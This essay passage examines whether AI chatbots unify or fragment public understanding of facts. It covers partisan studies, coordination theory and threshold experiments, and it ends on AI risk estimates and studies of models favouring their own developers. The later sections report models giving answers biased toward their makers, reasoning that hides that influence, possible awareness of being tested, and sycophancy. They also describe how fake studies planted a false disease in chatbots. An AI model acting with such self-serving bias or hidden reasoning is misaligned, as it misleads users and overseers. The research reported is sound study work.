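Grok's usual answers show why equal approval isn't enough. The gap between liberals' and conservatives' approval was as small as it was for the balanced answers, but both sides liked Grok's answers less. The gap was small partly because Grok leaned in different directions on different issues. Liberals approved of its answers on abortion and universal basic income more than conservatives did, and the reverse was true on deportation and taxing the wealthy. The other four models leaned liberal overall, but conservatives approved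 more than liberals did of most models' usual answers on school vouchers and on whether the constitution should protect hate speech.

On average, people's approval of the balanced answer was less than 10% lower than their approval of an answer written for their own side. This is encouraging for convergence, because it suggests that a balanced product wouldn't lose many partisans to a flattering one. But the drop varied widely. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion, and liberals' fell by 14% on cutting police budgets. Approval of 0.68 is also lukewarm on a scale where 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 is "agree". In daily use, people also know which product they are using, and the name Grok was enough to divide participants in Renault's experiment.

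An answer that both sides approve of may still be false or evasive. Suppose people ask whether a vaccine causes a certain disease, and the evidence clearly shows that it doesn't. A plain "no" might get an approval score of 0.9 from one side and 0.4 from the other, while saying that experts are still debating it might get 0.65 from both. Neither answer scores higher with both sides, so the rule would choose the misleading one. For this kind of reason, Stray and colleagues limit their definition to disputes about values, such as whether to support carbon taxes, and exclude factual questions, such as whether the climate is changing. They suggest that needing approval from opponents will encourage accuracy, but they haven't tested this on factual disputes.

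### Who sets the standard

OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have each built tests of their own models' political neutrality. A developer might ask for one essay supporting a policy and another opposing it, then compare how willing the model is to write each and how strong the arguments are. Stray and colleagues object that the companies disclose too little about their testing methods, don't use human ratings and consider only the American divide between left and right. A model that treats both requests equally could still lean to one side when a user asks a neutral question.

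The American government set its own standard in July 2025 with an order requiring federal contractors to supply "ideologically neutral" AI. The order, as quoted in The Argument, warns that built-in ideological bias can "distort the quality and accuracy of the output". A government has good reason to want accurate software, and the order covers federal purchases, not what citizens may use. But its title, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, mentions only one kind of bias. Officials who decide which answers count as neutral can reward the slant they prefer, and a developer that doesn't want to maintain two versions of a model may give everyone the same slant.

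Convergence makes this objection more serious. If most people in a country relied on the same three or four AI systems, pressure on those developers could change what most of the country reads, whereas pressure on one of hundreds of sources would affect few people. China's rules for public AI services show how far a government can go in controlling them. Approval by both sides would be harder for officials to control, although someone would still have to choose the questions and decide which groups count as sides.

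### More agreement or more politeness

A shared tool can help opponents express their existing views more forcefully. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) analysed millions of comments in Reddit's largest political forum from before and after the release of ChatGPT. Liberals' comments became more liberal and conservatives' more conservative. The average change would move a typical commenter on either side into the most extreme 30% of that side. Hostility and toxicity fell over the same period, even in comments that people seemed to have written themselves.

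Sycophancy is the likely cause of the rise in polarization. Comments that showed signs of AI assistance tended to echo the post they replied to, which reinforced agreement within a party more than it reduced disagreement between parties. The rise was concentrated among less active users, whose comments showed the most signs of AI use.

The study is weaker evidence about what people believe than about how they write. Wang and colleagues could only estimate which comments involved AI, and they measured political slant by comparing the comments' wording with that of speeches to Congress. If ChatGPT made people write more like politicians, their comments might have scored as more partisan even if their opinions hadn't changed. The researchers' checks suggest that the 2022 midterm elections, held the same month ChatGPT was released, don't explain the result.

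AI can also change what people believe about their opponents. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discussed an issue with a chatbot that spoke as a member of one party and either agreed or disagreed with them. Compared with a chatbot from the participant's own party that agreed, a chatbot from the other party that agreed reduced the gap between participants' warmth toward the two parties by 5.3 points, or about 11%. It also reduced how far apart they thought the parties were on the issue by 9.6 points, or about 19%. A chatbot from their own party that disagreed had smaller effects in the same direction.

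Participants didn't change their own positions, and almost all the effects had disappeared when the researchers surveyed them again at least a month later. They also found the conversations that challenged their expectations less satisfying, so people might not seek them out. The experiment is relevant to consensus reality because what opponents believe is a matter of fact that people often get wrong. But the researchers assigned the chatbot's positions regardless of how common they were in its party. A system that made opponents seem more agreeable than they are would improve relations but give people a new false belief about them.

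### The price of a common source

Opponents who share a source can also share its mistakes. During the conflict between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a false claim spread online that flight-tracking data showed China sending military aid to Iran. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, asked 11 leading chatbots about the claim, and six repeated it as fact. Grok's and Perplexity's accounts on X also said it was true. A Republican who asked Grok and a Democrat who asked Perplexity would have agreed on a false claim.

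One person can plant such an error. In 2024, the Swedish researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström invented an eye condition called bixonimania and uploaded two fake studies about it, whose acknowledgements thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy. Hindustan Times' *The fake disease that fooled AI* reports that Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and ChatGPT soon described it as real. Perplexity gave a figure for how common it was. ChatGPT no longer recognized the condition when the newspaper's columnist asked about it in 2026, about a month after *Nature* wrote about the hoax. Central sources can therefore also spread corrections widely once someone notices the error.

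Errors are harder to notice when every system makes the same ones. Suppose two systems are each wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong only 4% of the time, and a user who consults both will often see them disagree when one is wrong. If their errors are identical, consulting the second system won't reveal any of them. It isn't known how often leading systems make the same errors, but errors are common. HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026) reports a February 2025 test of five chatbots, in which experts found 49.6% of the answers problematic and the overall quality similar across products.

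Human fact-checking could weaken as people come to rely on AI. Since February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact has put claims to Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT just before publishing its own articles about them, and has found multiple errors in their answers. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* suggests that models do better with reliable evidence, which someone has to produce. But *@Grok Is This True?* reports that people proposed substantially fewer Community Notes after Grok arrived on X. Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou compared the three months after Grok's launch with the trend before it, and also found declines in contributors and ratings. Other changes at X could have contributed, but if AI is replacing the volunteers, it is removing one of the checks on its own mistakes.

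A common source could also narrow the range of ideas. Stray and colleagues cite research by Zhang and colleagues showing that models' usual answers under-represent the range of possible responses. In a small test described in The Argument, Kelsey Piper asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek the same 15 questions and found similar liberal, secular values in several languages, including those whose speakers often don't share such values. These findings fit the review by Yang and colleagues, which concluded that AI is already making ideas more uniform. If 70% of experts favour one theory and 30% another, a system that always gives the majority view will leave its users unaware of the dispute, even though the minority may be right.

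The same AI system can give different answers to the same question. According to HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026), researchers asked ChatGPT to judge more than 700 scientific claims, repeating each question ten times in identical words. For several claims, it answered "true" five times and "false" five times. Two people asking the same question could therefore come away with opposite beliefs by chance. This would make the system weaker as a shared source, but it wouldn't sort people into enclaves, because the errors wouldn't follow party lines.

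### What would favour convergence

An experiment could recruit Democrats and Republicans, give a random half of them free access to the same AI system for a year, and test everyone on disputed facts before and after. If the gap between the parties' answers shrank more among those with access, that would be evidence of convergence, provided that the system's answers were accurate and the change lasted. A wider gap would be evidence of fragmentation. Researchers would also need to let some participants choose their own system, since people may not stay with a neutral one when a partisan one is available.

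Outside experiments, the best evidence would be whether people accept an unwelcome correction when they know which product it came from. Audits could also track whether the products that different parties prefer contradict each other more or less often on checkable facts over time. Growing agreement between the products would favour convergence only if people on both sides continued to believe their answers. If one party came to see ChatGPT as the other side's product and switched to a different one, near-identical answers would do little to preserve a shared understanding of reality.

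Both predictions could be right, but on different questions. Systems that share a source for election results should usually name the same winner. In the first hours after a shooting, there may be no such source, and the systems may contradict each other or repeat the same rumour. Whether the winner's policies are fair is a question of values, and people can use AI systems to help them argue for what they already think. A country's citizens might therefore agree more about vote counts and vaccines but disagree more about the nature of a recent attack and how the government should respond.

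## What disagreement about facts does to cooperation

The effect of a factual disagreement on cooperation depends on the kind of cooperation people are attempting. The 2023 argument ends with the claim, which is older than AI, that people who no longer agree on the facts will find it harder to act together. This is often true, but people who disagree about a great deal still trade, vote and pay taxes together. People can also fail to cooperate when they agree on every relevant fact.

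### Why agreement may not be enough

The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic account of collective action problems in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that the members of a large group may all want the same thing while none has enough reason to pay for it, because each benefits whether or not they contribute. Suppose 100 households live behind a weak river bank, and every £100 spent on strengthening it is worth £5 to each of them. A household that spends £100 creates £500 of protection but gets only £5 of it, so it does best to spend nothing, whatever the others do. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Olson thought small groups might overcome the problem, but large ones usually need compulsion or a separate reward for contributors.

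More agreement about the facts wouldn't help these households. They could all know the exact figures and still spend nothing.

Shared knowledge matters more when contributions work only if enough people make them. Suppose instead that each household must spend £100 on its own stretch of the riverbank, and that one weak stretch would cause a flood costing every household £1,000. A household should do the work if it expects all the others to, but not if it expects even one to refuse, because its money would be wasted. This is a coordination game, and *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* gives a climate version. If warming above 2°C would be catastrophic, and large emitters such as China and the United States all had to cut emissions to prevent it, each would have an interest in cutting as long as it was confident that enough others would.

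This kind of confidence often depends on common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* gives the example of a pedestrian who causes a small traffic jam because she, unlike the motorists, hasn't noticed that the light is red. The entry traces the idea to David Hume, who argued in 1740 that people can coordinate only if they know what behaviour to expect from one another.

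The political scientist Michael Chwe applied the idea to public ceremonies in *Rational Ritual* (2001), where he argued that they help people coordinate because everyone present can see that everyone else is taking part. He had used the same reasoning in *Culture, Circles, and Commercials* (1998) to explain why talking in inward-facing circles helps people coordinate, and why companies tend to advertise "social" goods on popular and expensive television shows. Someone deciding whether to buy such a product wants to know whether other people will buy it too. A viewer who sees it advertised during a show that millions watch learns about the product, and also learns that millions of others have just heard about it.

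If ChatGPT privately gave every resident of a town the same flood warning tonight, they would all know about the danger by morning, but none would know that the others did. People can therefore learn the same facts from an AI system without expecting others to accept them, and that expectation is part of consensus reality.

### Two groups and one barrier

People's beliefs about a danger, and their beliefs about what others believe, can each prevent cooperation. Suppose a flood would cost each of two groups 10, and a barrier would prevent it if both groups pay 3. One group's payment alone achieves nothing. A group that puts the risk at 35% expects the barrier to save it 3.5, so its expected gain after paying is 0.5. The table gives each group's expected gain if both pay, based on its own estimate of the risk.

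| What the groups believe | First group's gain | Second group's gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both put the risk at 35% | 0.5 | 0.5 | Both can agree to pay |
| The first says 60%, the second 10% | 3 | −2 | The second refuses |
| Both say 60%, but each thinks the other says 10% | 3 | 3 | Each expects the other to refuse, so neither pays |

When the groups disagree, the average estimate is still 35%, but prevention fails. It also fails when both secretly put the risk at 60%, although each would gain six times as much as when both put it at 35%.

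Knowing each other's estimates may not be enough for cooperation either. Suppose both groups estimate 60% and each knows the other's estimate, but the first group thinks the second still considers the first sceptical. The first group then expects the second to hold back, so it holds back too. This is why the definition of common knowledge requires both groups to know the estimates, to know that they both know them, and so on.

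The agreement is also fragile when both groups put the risk at 35%. Each group risks 3 to save 3.5, so it should pay only if it is at least 86% sure that the other will. If both put the risk at 60%, 50% would be enough.

Americans seem to agree about climate change more than they realize. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* reports that 66% of Americans worry about climate change, but that the average guess is 43%. Depending on the question, between 79% and 88% of the people surveyed underestimated how many Americans share this worry or support a particular major climate policy. Someone who thinks most people are indifferent has less reason to expect their help, though these figures don't show how much more Americans would do if they knew the truth.

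### Paying, promising and compelling

The two groups that disagree about the flood can still cooperate if one pays the other. The first group expects to gain 3 from the barrier and the second expects to lose 2, so the first can cover the second's loss and still gain 1. If it paid 2.5, each group would expect to gain 0.5, the same as if both had put the risk at 35%. Side payments let both groups benefit, by their own estimates, as long as the average of the two estimates is at least 30%, rather than requiring each estimate to reach 30%.

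Such a payment depends on trust or enforcement. If the first group hands over 2.5 in advance, the second does better, on its own estimate, by keeping the money and risking the flood instead of contributing. The first group could promise to pay once the second has contributed, but the second would have to trust that promise. The two groups could also leave the money with someone they both trust.

The second group might also be bluffing. It could put the risk at 35% but claim to believe 10% so that it gets paid for something it would have done anyway. The first group can't easily tell honest doubt from bargaining, and if the groups already distrust each other, it may mistake a sincere sceptic for an extortionist. Still, Gosnell and Tavoni (2017), in *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations*, note that some countries have apparently used bilateral side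 deals to encourage less motivated countries to act. A joint announcement by the United States and China on reducing emissions is commonly read this way.

Where both groups secretly agree, they don't need a side payment. Each can sign a promise to pay 3 that takes effect only if the other signs too. A group that puts the risk at 60% loses nothing by signing, however sceptical it thinks the other group is. Cashman (2026), in *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device*, proposes something similar for people who are afraid to speak out alone. A "Social Assurance Contract" keeps their signatures private until enough people have signed, then publishes all the names together, or publishes none if too few sign. Cashman distinguishes this fear from misjudging what others privately think, since people may know that others agree with them and still not want to go first. Neither kind of contract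 would persuade a group that really puts the risk at 10%.

Trust depends on people's beliefs about each other as well as their goodwill. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) models a prisoner's dilemma in which players may hold different and possibly mistaken beliefs about how altruistic the others are. Cooperation depends more on these beliefs than on actual altruism, and it can survive among players who are on average only weakly altruistic. It can also collapse when a player correctly believes that cooperating is worthwhile but isn't confident enough of it. An AI system that made people unsure about each other could therefore damage cooperation without telling them anything false about the danger they share.

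Enforcement can get the sceptics to contribute without changing their minds. A penalty of more than 2 for refusing would make the second group contribute, provided it expected the first group to contribute too. Governments do this with taxes, and a resident who thinks a flood barrier is a waste of money still has to help pay for it.

### Experiments with a dangerous threshold

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, the economists Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested how groups behave when they must jointly contribute enough to prevent a disaster. They put 400 students in Germany into groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to 20 chips, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each group member €0.05. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost about €15. Before choosing, each player proposed a group target and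 pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

When players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, groups avoided the loss in 18 of 20 games. In half of these games the size of the loss was uncertain, which made no significant difference. In another 20 games, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and groups contributed fewer than 80 on average. The loss was certain in 16 of these games and at least 80% likely in the other four. Players who didn't know the threshold proposed higher targets, averaging about 166 chips, but most then gave less than they had pledged.

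Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, explain why cooperation should collapse at a particular level of uncertainty. Suppose the threshold lies between 145 and 155 chips, with every value equally likely, and the group is on course to give 155. A player who withholds one expensive chip saves €0.95, its price minus the €0.05 it would have paid back. Withholding it also adds a tenth to the chance of losing €15, an expected cost of €1.50, so the player should contribute the chip. If the range is twice as wide, withholding the chip adds only a twentieth to that chance, an expected cost of €0.75, so the player should keep it. Contributing stops being worthwhile when the range is wider than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

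| Possible thresholds | Expected cost of withholding one chip | Result in ten groups |
|---|---|---|
| 150 only | €15.00 | Eight avoided the loss |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | Four were certain to avoid it, and six had at least a 30% chance |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | None avoided it |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | None avoided it |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | One had a 7% chance of avoiding it |

The results fit the theory closely. But the results for the known threshold and the widest range match those from 2012, down to the single group with a 7% chance, so the later paper probably reuses the data from those games.

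These experiments tested uncertainty, not disagreement. All the players had the same information about the threshold and knew that the others had it too. Their failure shows that a group can agree on everything it can know and still not cooperate if that knowledge is too vague.

In theory, disagreement can do more harm than uncertainty over the same range. Suppose five of the ten players are sure the threshold is 145, the other five are sure it is 155, everyone knows this, and each player cares only about money. A total of 155 isn't stable, because the first five believe ten of those chips are unnecessary, and each of them would hold some back. At any total below 155, the other five believe the loss is coming anyway, so they would give nothing. Five players have only 100 chips between them, so neither half can reach its own figure alone. Self-interested players would therefore contribute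 nothing. If all ten instead agreed that the threshold lay somewhere between 145 and 155, they would have reason to contribute 155. Real players are more generous than this, and no experiment described here tested such a disagreement.

A newer experiment suggests that uncertainty does less damage to cooperation when the goal is easier to reach. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell put 750 people in groups of five. Players contributed tokens over ten rounds, and after each round they saw what the others had given. When the average threshold was 100 tokens, half of what the group had, contributions were about the same whether or not players knew the exact figure. All of the groups that knew it gave at least 100 tokens, as did 80% of the groups told only that it lay between 50 and 150.

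When the threshold averaged 150 tokens, 64% of groups that knew it exactly gave at least that much, compared with 28% of groups told that it lay between 100 and 200. Certainty therefore did not guarantee success when groups had to contribute a lot. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* also reports that people cooperate more when a threshold is uncertain than when there is none.

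### When people have different information

People can have the same facts without knowing that others have them. In *Common knowledge promotes cooperation in the threshold public goods game* (2022), Deutchman, Amir and colleagues ran three studies with 5,580 people in which a group had to reach a minimum contribution. Participants were more likely to contribute when the threshold was common knowledge than when they knew it only privately. The researchers attribute this to what participants expected others to do and how sure they were about it. This is the best evidence here that AI systems could weaken cooperation by replacing public news with private answers, even if everyone got the same answers.

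People who receive different information can sometimes overcome this by talking. Cox and Stoddard (2018), in *Common-Value Public Goods and Informational Social Dilemmas*, put students in groups of three for ten rounds. In each round, they could keep a token or put it in a common pool, where it would pay every member either 1.1 tokens or nothing, with equal probability. Each player got a private hint about whether the pool would pay, which was right 80% of the time. In some groups, players could then tell the others whether their hint was good or bad, and they could lie. A player with a bad hint might profit from calling it good, because if the hint was wrong, the others' tokens would pay out.

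Private hints alone didn't significantly change how often players contributed overall. When players could talk, they reported good hints truthfully 98% of the time and bad hints 89% of the time. They followed the majority of the three hints in 83.5% of decisions, and made fewer mistakes when their own hint was wrong. But when the game made lying more profitable, players lied more about bad hints, and talking helped less. In two of the three versions with messages, players also became less likely to contribute after someone in their group had behaved suspiciously, for example by reporting a good hint and then keeping their token.

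The players in this experiment could combine their hints because they mostly believed one another. People who get different facts from different AI systems could do the same by comparing what they have learned, but fragmented groups, by definition, don't do this.

Knowing that the other side has looked for information can help people cooperate, even if they don't know what it found. In *You Know, So I Know!* (Stangenberg and Xu, 2025), pairs of people were asked to contribute to a project without knowing whether it needed 10 or 20 units of money. Pairs succeeded 27% of the time. The rate rose to 39% when players could get a private hint that was 90% accurate, and to 50% when each player could also see whether the other had got a hint, but not the hint itself. Opponents might benefit similarly from knowing that they had both consulted the same reliable AI system. The benefit would probably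 be smaller if they had consulted rival systems and each side considered the other's biased.

Mock lawsuits provide better evidence about disagreement itself. In experiments during the 1990s, pairs of people played the two sides in an accident case, with an injured motorcyclist suing the driver for $100,000. Both sides knew they had read the same information, but each tended to expect a judgment in its own favour. Pairs whose expectations were further apart settled less often. Pairs settled more often if they learned which side they were on only after reading the case, which suggests that biased expectations were causing the failures to settle. The experiments also show that people with the same information can form conflicting beliefs.

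None of these experiments gave groups conflicting accounts from rival AI systems and then asked them to share a cost. Researchers could do this by adapting the threshold game. Members of some groups would all consult the same system about the danger threshold, while members of other groups would be split between two systems that gave different figures. If the split groups contributed less, researchers could let some of them compare answers or make side payments and test whether this restored cooperation.

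### What the pandemic can tell us

Covid-19 is a clear example of people disagreeing about a shared danger. *Polarization and Public Health* (Allcott, Boxell and colleagues, 2020) used smartphone location data to study how much Americans stayed at home early in the pandemic. People in more Republican areas reduced their movements less, even after the researchers accounted for local rules, population density and case numbers. In surveys, Republicans also expected the pandemic to be less severe and reported less social distancing than Democrats.

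This pattern doesn't prove that beliefs about the virus caused the difference in behaviour. Republicans may have stayed at home less because they thought the risk was low. They may also have cared more about individual freedom, or come to associate precautions with Democrats. Someone who had already decided to go out might have justified it by saying the virus wasn't dangerous. If political identity was the main cause, giving both parties the same facts would have changed little.

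Comparing people within one party's audience makes it easier to separate the effects of beliefs from those of party identity. *Misinformation During a Pandemic* (Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues, 2020) did this with the audiences of two popular Fox News shows. Tucker Carlson warned viewers about the coronavirus from early February 2020, while Sean Hannity at first played down the danger. Hannity's viewers changed their behaviour later than other Fox viewers, and Carlson's changed theirs earlier. Early in the pandemic, places where Hannity's show was more popular relative to Carlson's had more cases and deaths.

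The two audiences may have differed in other ways, although the researchers tried to rule this out by using differences in viewing caused by local sunset times. If they succeeded, the information people receive can affect how they respond to a shared danger, independently of their party. This supports part of the argument about AI systems. But the television hosts addressed millions of people at once on a subject that everyone was following, and most conversations with AI systems differ in both respects.

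### Cooperation without agreement

People can cooperate for different reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorized agreements" for cases where people accept a particular outcome without settling the deeper questions behind it. He was writing mainly about judges, who may agree on how to decide a case while holding different theories of law. In the flood example, if the barrier carried a road worth more than 2 to the second group, that group would pay its share while still thinking the danger was exaggerated. Disagreement can also make some cooperation possible, as when one investor sells shares to another because they expect the price to move in different directions.

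Such agreements have limits. If someone built a better road nearby, the second group would have no reason to maintain the barrier. If a measure only reduces a risk, sceptics of that risk have no other reason to support it, so it would need side payments or enforcement. Sunstein's idea also fits disagreements about principles better than disagreements about whether a danger exists.

Many failures to cooperate stem more from interests than from beliefs. Suppose both groups know for certain that the flood is coming, but the flood would cost the second group only 2. That group would still refuse to pay 3. To an outsider, this could look like a disagreement about the risk, particularly if the group found it more respectable to question the forecasts than to admit it didn't care about its neighbours' losses. The conflict of interests would then be causing the disagreement, and better information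 wouldn't end it.

Climate negotiations show that governments can agree on a goal without doing enough to meet it. In the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, governments accepted that warming should stay below 2°C, but the cuts they pledged virtually guaranteed that they would miss the target, according to Barrett and Dannenberg. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing countries' incentives. The Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, restricted trade with countries that hadn't joined, so a country could lose more by refusing to join than it saved.

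People who disagree about a danger can still cooperate through voting, taxes and treaties, but they have to agree on some other facts. The losing side has to accept that it lost the vote, and members of a treaty have to agree on who has broken it. A society could therefore survive a deep disagreement about flood risk more easily than a disagreement about who won the election that decided whether to build a flood barrier. By this reasoning, AI systems that gave conflicting answers about election results would do more harm than systems that gave conflicting forecasts.

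### When differing beliefs help

Disagreement can also help a group find the truth. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority can be much more reliable than any of its members. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all repeat one AI system's answer, they share its errors and lose this advantage.

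Dividing the same 101 people among several systems provides little of the benefit of diverse opinion. Suppose they form three blocs of nearly equal size, and everyone in a bloc repeats its system's answer. If each system is right 60% of the time and the systems' errors are independent, the majority will be right about 65% of the time, because the 101 votes reflect only three separate judgments.

Diverse beliefs also keep people investigating ideas that the majority would drop. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled this in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). His simulated scientists choose between two methods, use whichever they think is better and share the results with their contacts. If everyone hears everything at once, a few unlucky results can make the whole group abandon the better method, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Groups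 do better if some members hear less from the others or hold their initial views more firmly. But when the scientists have few contacts and are very stubborn, they can remain divided long after they have enough evidence to agree.

Zollman's real-world example is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large study failed to find bacteria in patients' stomachs, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s, and they were right. If a few more researchers had kept pursuing the idea in the 1950s, they might have found the cause decades earlier.

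Differing beliefs are most useful while a group is still looking for an answer, provided that people share their results and can be persuaded by them. Two towns could hire different engineers to study the same river, then compare the reports before deciding whether to build a barrier. Their disagreement becomes harmful if it lasts until flood season, each town needs the other's money, and neither can pay or compel the other to contribute. AI systems could make either outcome more likely, depending on whether people use them to find evidence others have missed or to avoid hearing what others have found.

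## Whether a divided public can discuss existential risk

Towns that disagree about flood risk will eventually see a flood and can then build a better barrier, but an existential catastrophe would leave no chance to try again. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that waiting for more advanced AI before acting may mean acting too late. People therefore have to use arguments and forecasts to decide what to do, before any event settles who was right. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that persuasive AI would make this "conversation as a species" harder.

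### Why this conversation is harder than most

Decades without an AI catastrophe would do little to settle how likely one is. Suppose an optimist puts the chance at 1% per decade and a pessimist puts it at 20%, and an observer thinks each equally likely to be right. After a decade without a catastrophe, the observer should think the optimist about 55% likely to be right, because 0.99/(0.99 + 0.80) is about 0.55. After three such decades, the figure would be only 65%.

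Near misses provide some evidence about existential risk. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how the Soviet officer Vasili Arkhipov talked a submarine captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. But people can take the same near miss as proof of great danger or proof that safeguards work.

Most people also have to rely on experts, who disagree enormously. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. In its survey, the experts least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned. Learning about the subject may make people more worried, or worried people may be more likely to study it. Someone who wants to follow the experts must therefore decide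 which experts to trust.

Prevention may also require agreement between countries. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that when many groups can build something dangerous, the least cautious group may decide the outcome. If ten groups each had an independent 90% chance of holding back, there would be only about a 35% chance that all ten did. That chance depends heavily on the number of groups, and few organizations can currently build the most advanced systems.

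Some of the disagreement is about values rather than forecasts. Hendrycks and colleagues quote the AI researcher Richard Sutton's view that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that people shouldn't resist it.

### What AI systems say about the risk

AI models' estimates of existential risk from AI vary much less than experts' estimates do. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers had answered the same question.

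| Respondents | Median | Mean | Middle 90% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 5% | 16.2% | 0% to 70% |
| AI models | 10.0% | 10.2% | 3.5% to 15.8% |

The models' agreement is weak evidence that 10% is correct. Kauk thinks their answers probably reflect the same published material, including surveys of experts, and developers' choices in later training. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities. Newer models agreed more closely with one another than older ones did, though their estimates were no higher.

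Kauk compared developers grouped by region. Chinese models gave odds of catastrophe about 1.25 times those given by American models, which would turn an estimate of 10% into about 12%. This small difference is uncertain because a joint test of all the regions fell just short of statistical significance.

The difference between cheap and expensive models was larger. After adjusting for other characteristics, Kauk estimated that a typical model would answer 7.0% if it cost $0.03 per million input tokens and 13.2% if it cost $16. If companies give their cheaper models to people who don't pay, those people might hear lower estimates than paying customers do, which would divide users by spending rather than by party.

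Even if people choose AI systems along party lines, this could do little to divide them over these estimates. Suppose one system gives 3.5% and another 15.8%, and the share of people choosing each system differs between the parties by 20 percentage points, about the largest gap in the experiment by Törnberg and colleagues. If everyone adopted their system's figure, the parties' average estimates would differ by about 2.5 points. The greater danger is false consensus, because a user who is told "about 10%" may not learn that the researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 100%.

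Kauk used a single English prompt that required a number, without web search or a developer's instructions. A consumer chatbot might describe the debate instead of giving a number. Differences between models and their reasoning settings explained only 54% of the variation in single answers. The rest came from models giving different answers when Kauk repeated the question, so two users of the same system could also get different figures.

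### Asking a company's product about the company

Someone who asks ChatGPT whether OpenAI is taking enough care is asking OpenAI's own product. Several companies' models seem to favour their makers. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies about 206 negative news stories on those companies, using 25 types of question, including whether a story was correct and how it reflected on the company. AI judges then rated how favourable each answer was.

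Finke and Casper measured partiality as how much more favourable a model is to its own maker than to other companies. They adjusted for some models being more favourable to every company and some stories being more damaging than others. A score of 1 would mean that a model was entirely favourable to its maker and entirely unfavourable to every other company, and 0 that it treated them alike. The average was 0.148 for xAI's models (about 0.6 points on the judges' five-point scale), 0.082 for DeepSeek's, 0.047 for Anthropic's and 0.036 for OpenAI's (about 0.14 points). Finke and Casper found no clear partiality in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba.

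A DeepSeek model rejected tighter regulation of DeepSeek after reading that OpenAI had accused the company of improperly harvesting its data. "Regulation should follow evidence, not competitive panic," it wrote. Finke and Casper selected this example because it was unusually favourable to DeepSeek. OpenAI is also a competitor, which is a fair reason to treat its accusation with caution.

Each company may have trained its models to protect the company, or the partiality may be a side effect of training. Finke and Casper also consider whether the models developed this tendency on their own. At each of the four companies whose models showed partiality, the newest model was the least partial. That could be progress, but newer models may also be better at recognizing when they are being tested.

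A model can also behave differently from the product built on it. *Relative Bias* (2025) found that the Meta AI chatbot was evasive on sensitive questions about Meta, while the freely available version of its underlying model, Llama 4, showed no significant bias on the same questions. A model's behavior may also depend on what it has been told about itself. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models' preferences followed the identity that researchers assigned them, even when that identity was false.

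The company named in a question can affect even a forecast about AI in general. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user considering an investment asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the possible investment was in Anthropic than when it was in another company. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini showed a slight bias against Google.

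A model might have taken the question about the bubble to be partly about the company's own prospects, but that explanation is harder to defend for another test. In it, the user shared a post criticizing language models, then asked how likely it was that any company would use them to reach artificial general intelligence, AI that roughly matches human abilities in all areas. Two Claude models gave higher probabilities when the post tagged Anthropic. Their reasoning mostly didn't mention this influence, so reading it would have given a user little warning. Many of the biases were small, and Betley and colleagues developed their tests mainly on Claude, which makes the comparison with other companies' models less fair.

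Neither of these studies asked about extinction. An auditor could put Kauk's question to each model twice, once about its own developer's systems and once about a rival's. No published audit appears to have compared what different companies' systems say about regulating AI in general.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether AI systems' answers change what users believe about existential risk. The persuasion experiments described earlier make some short-term effect likely, but they covered other subjects. The nearest comparison, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), surveyed a Harvard audience before and after a human speaker's talk of about 13 minutes on the case that advanced AI threatens extinction, followed by a moderated conversation. A similar study could randomly assign people to discuss the risk with different AI systems or to discuss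 something else, then repeat the survey months later.

### Concern by party and country

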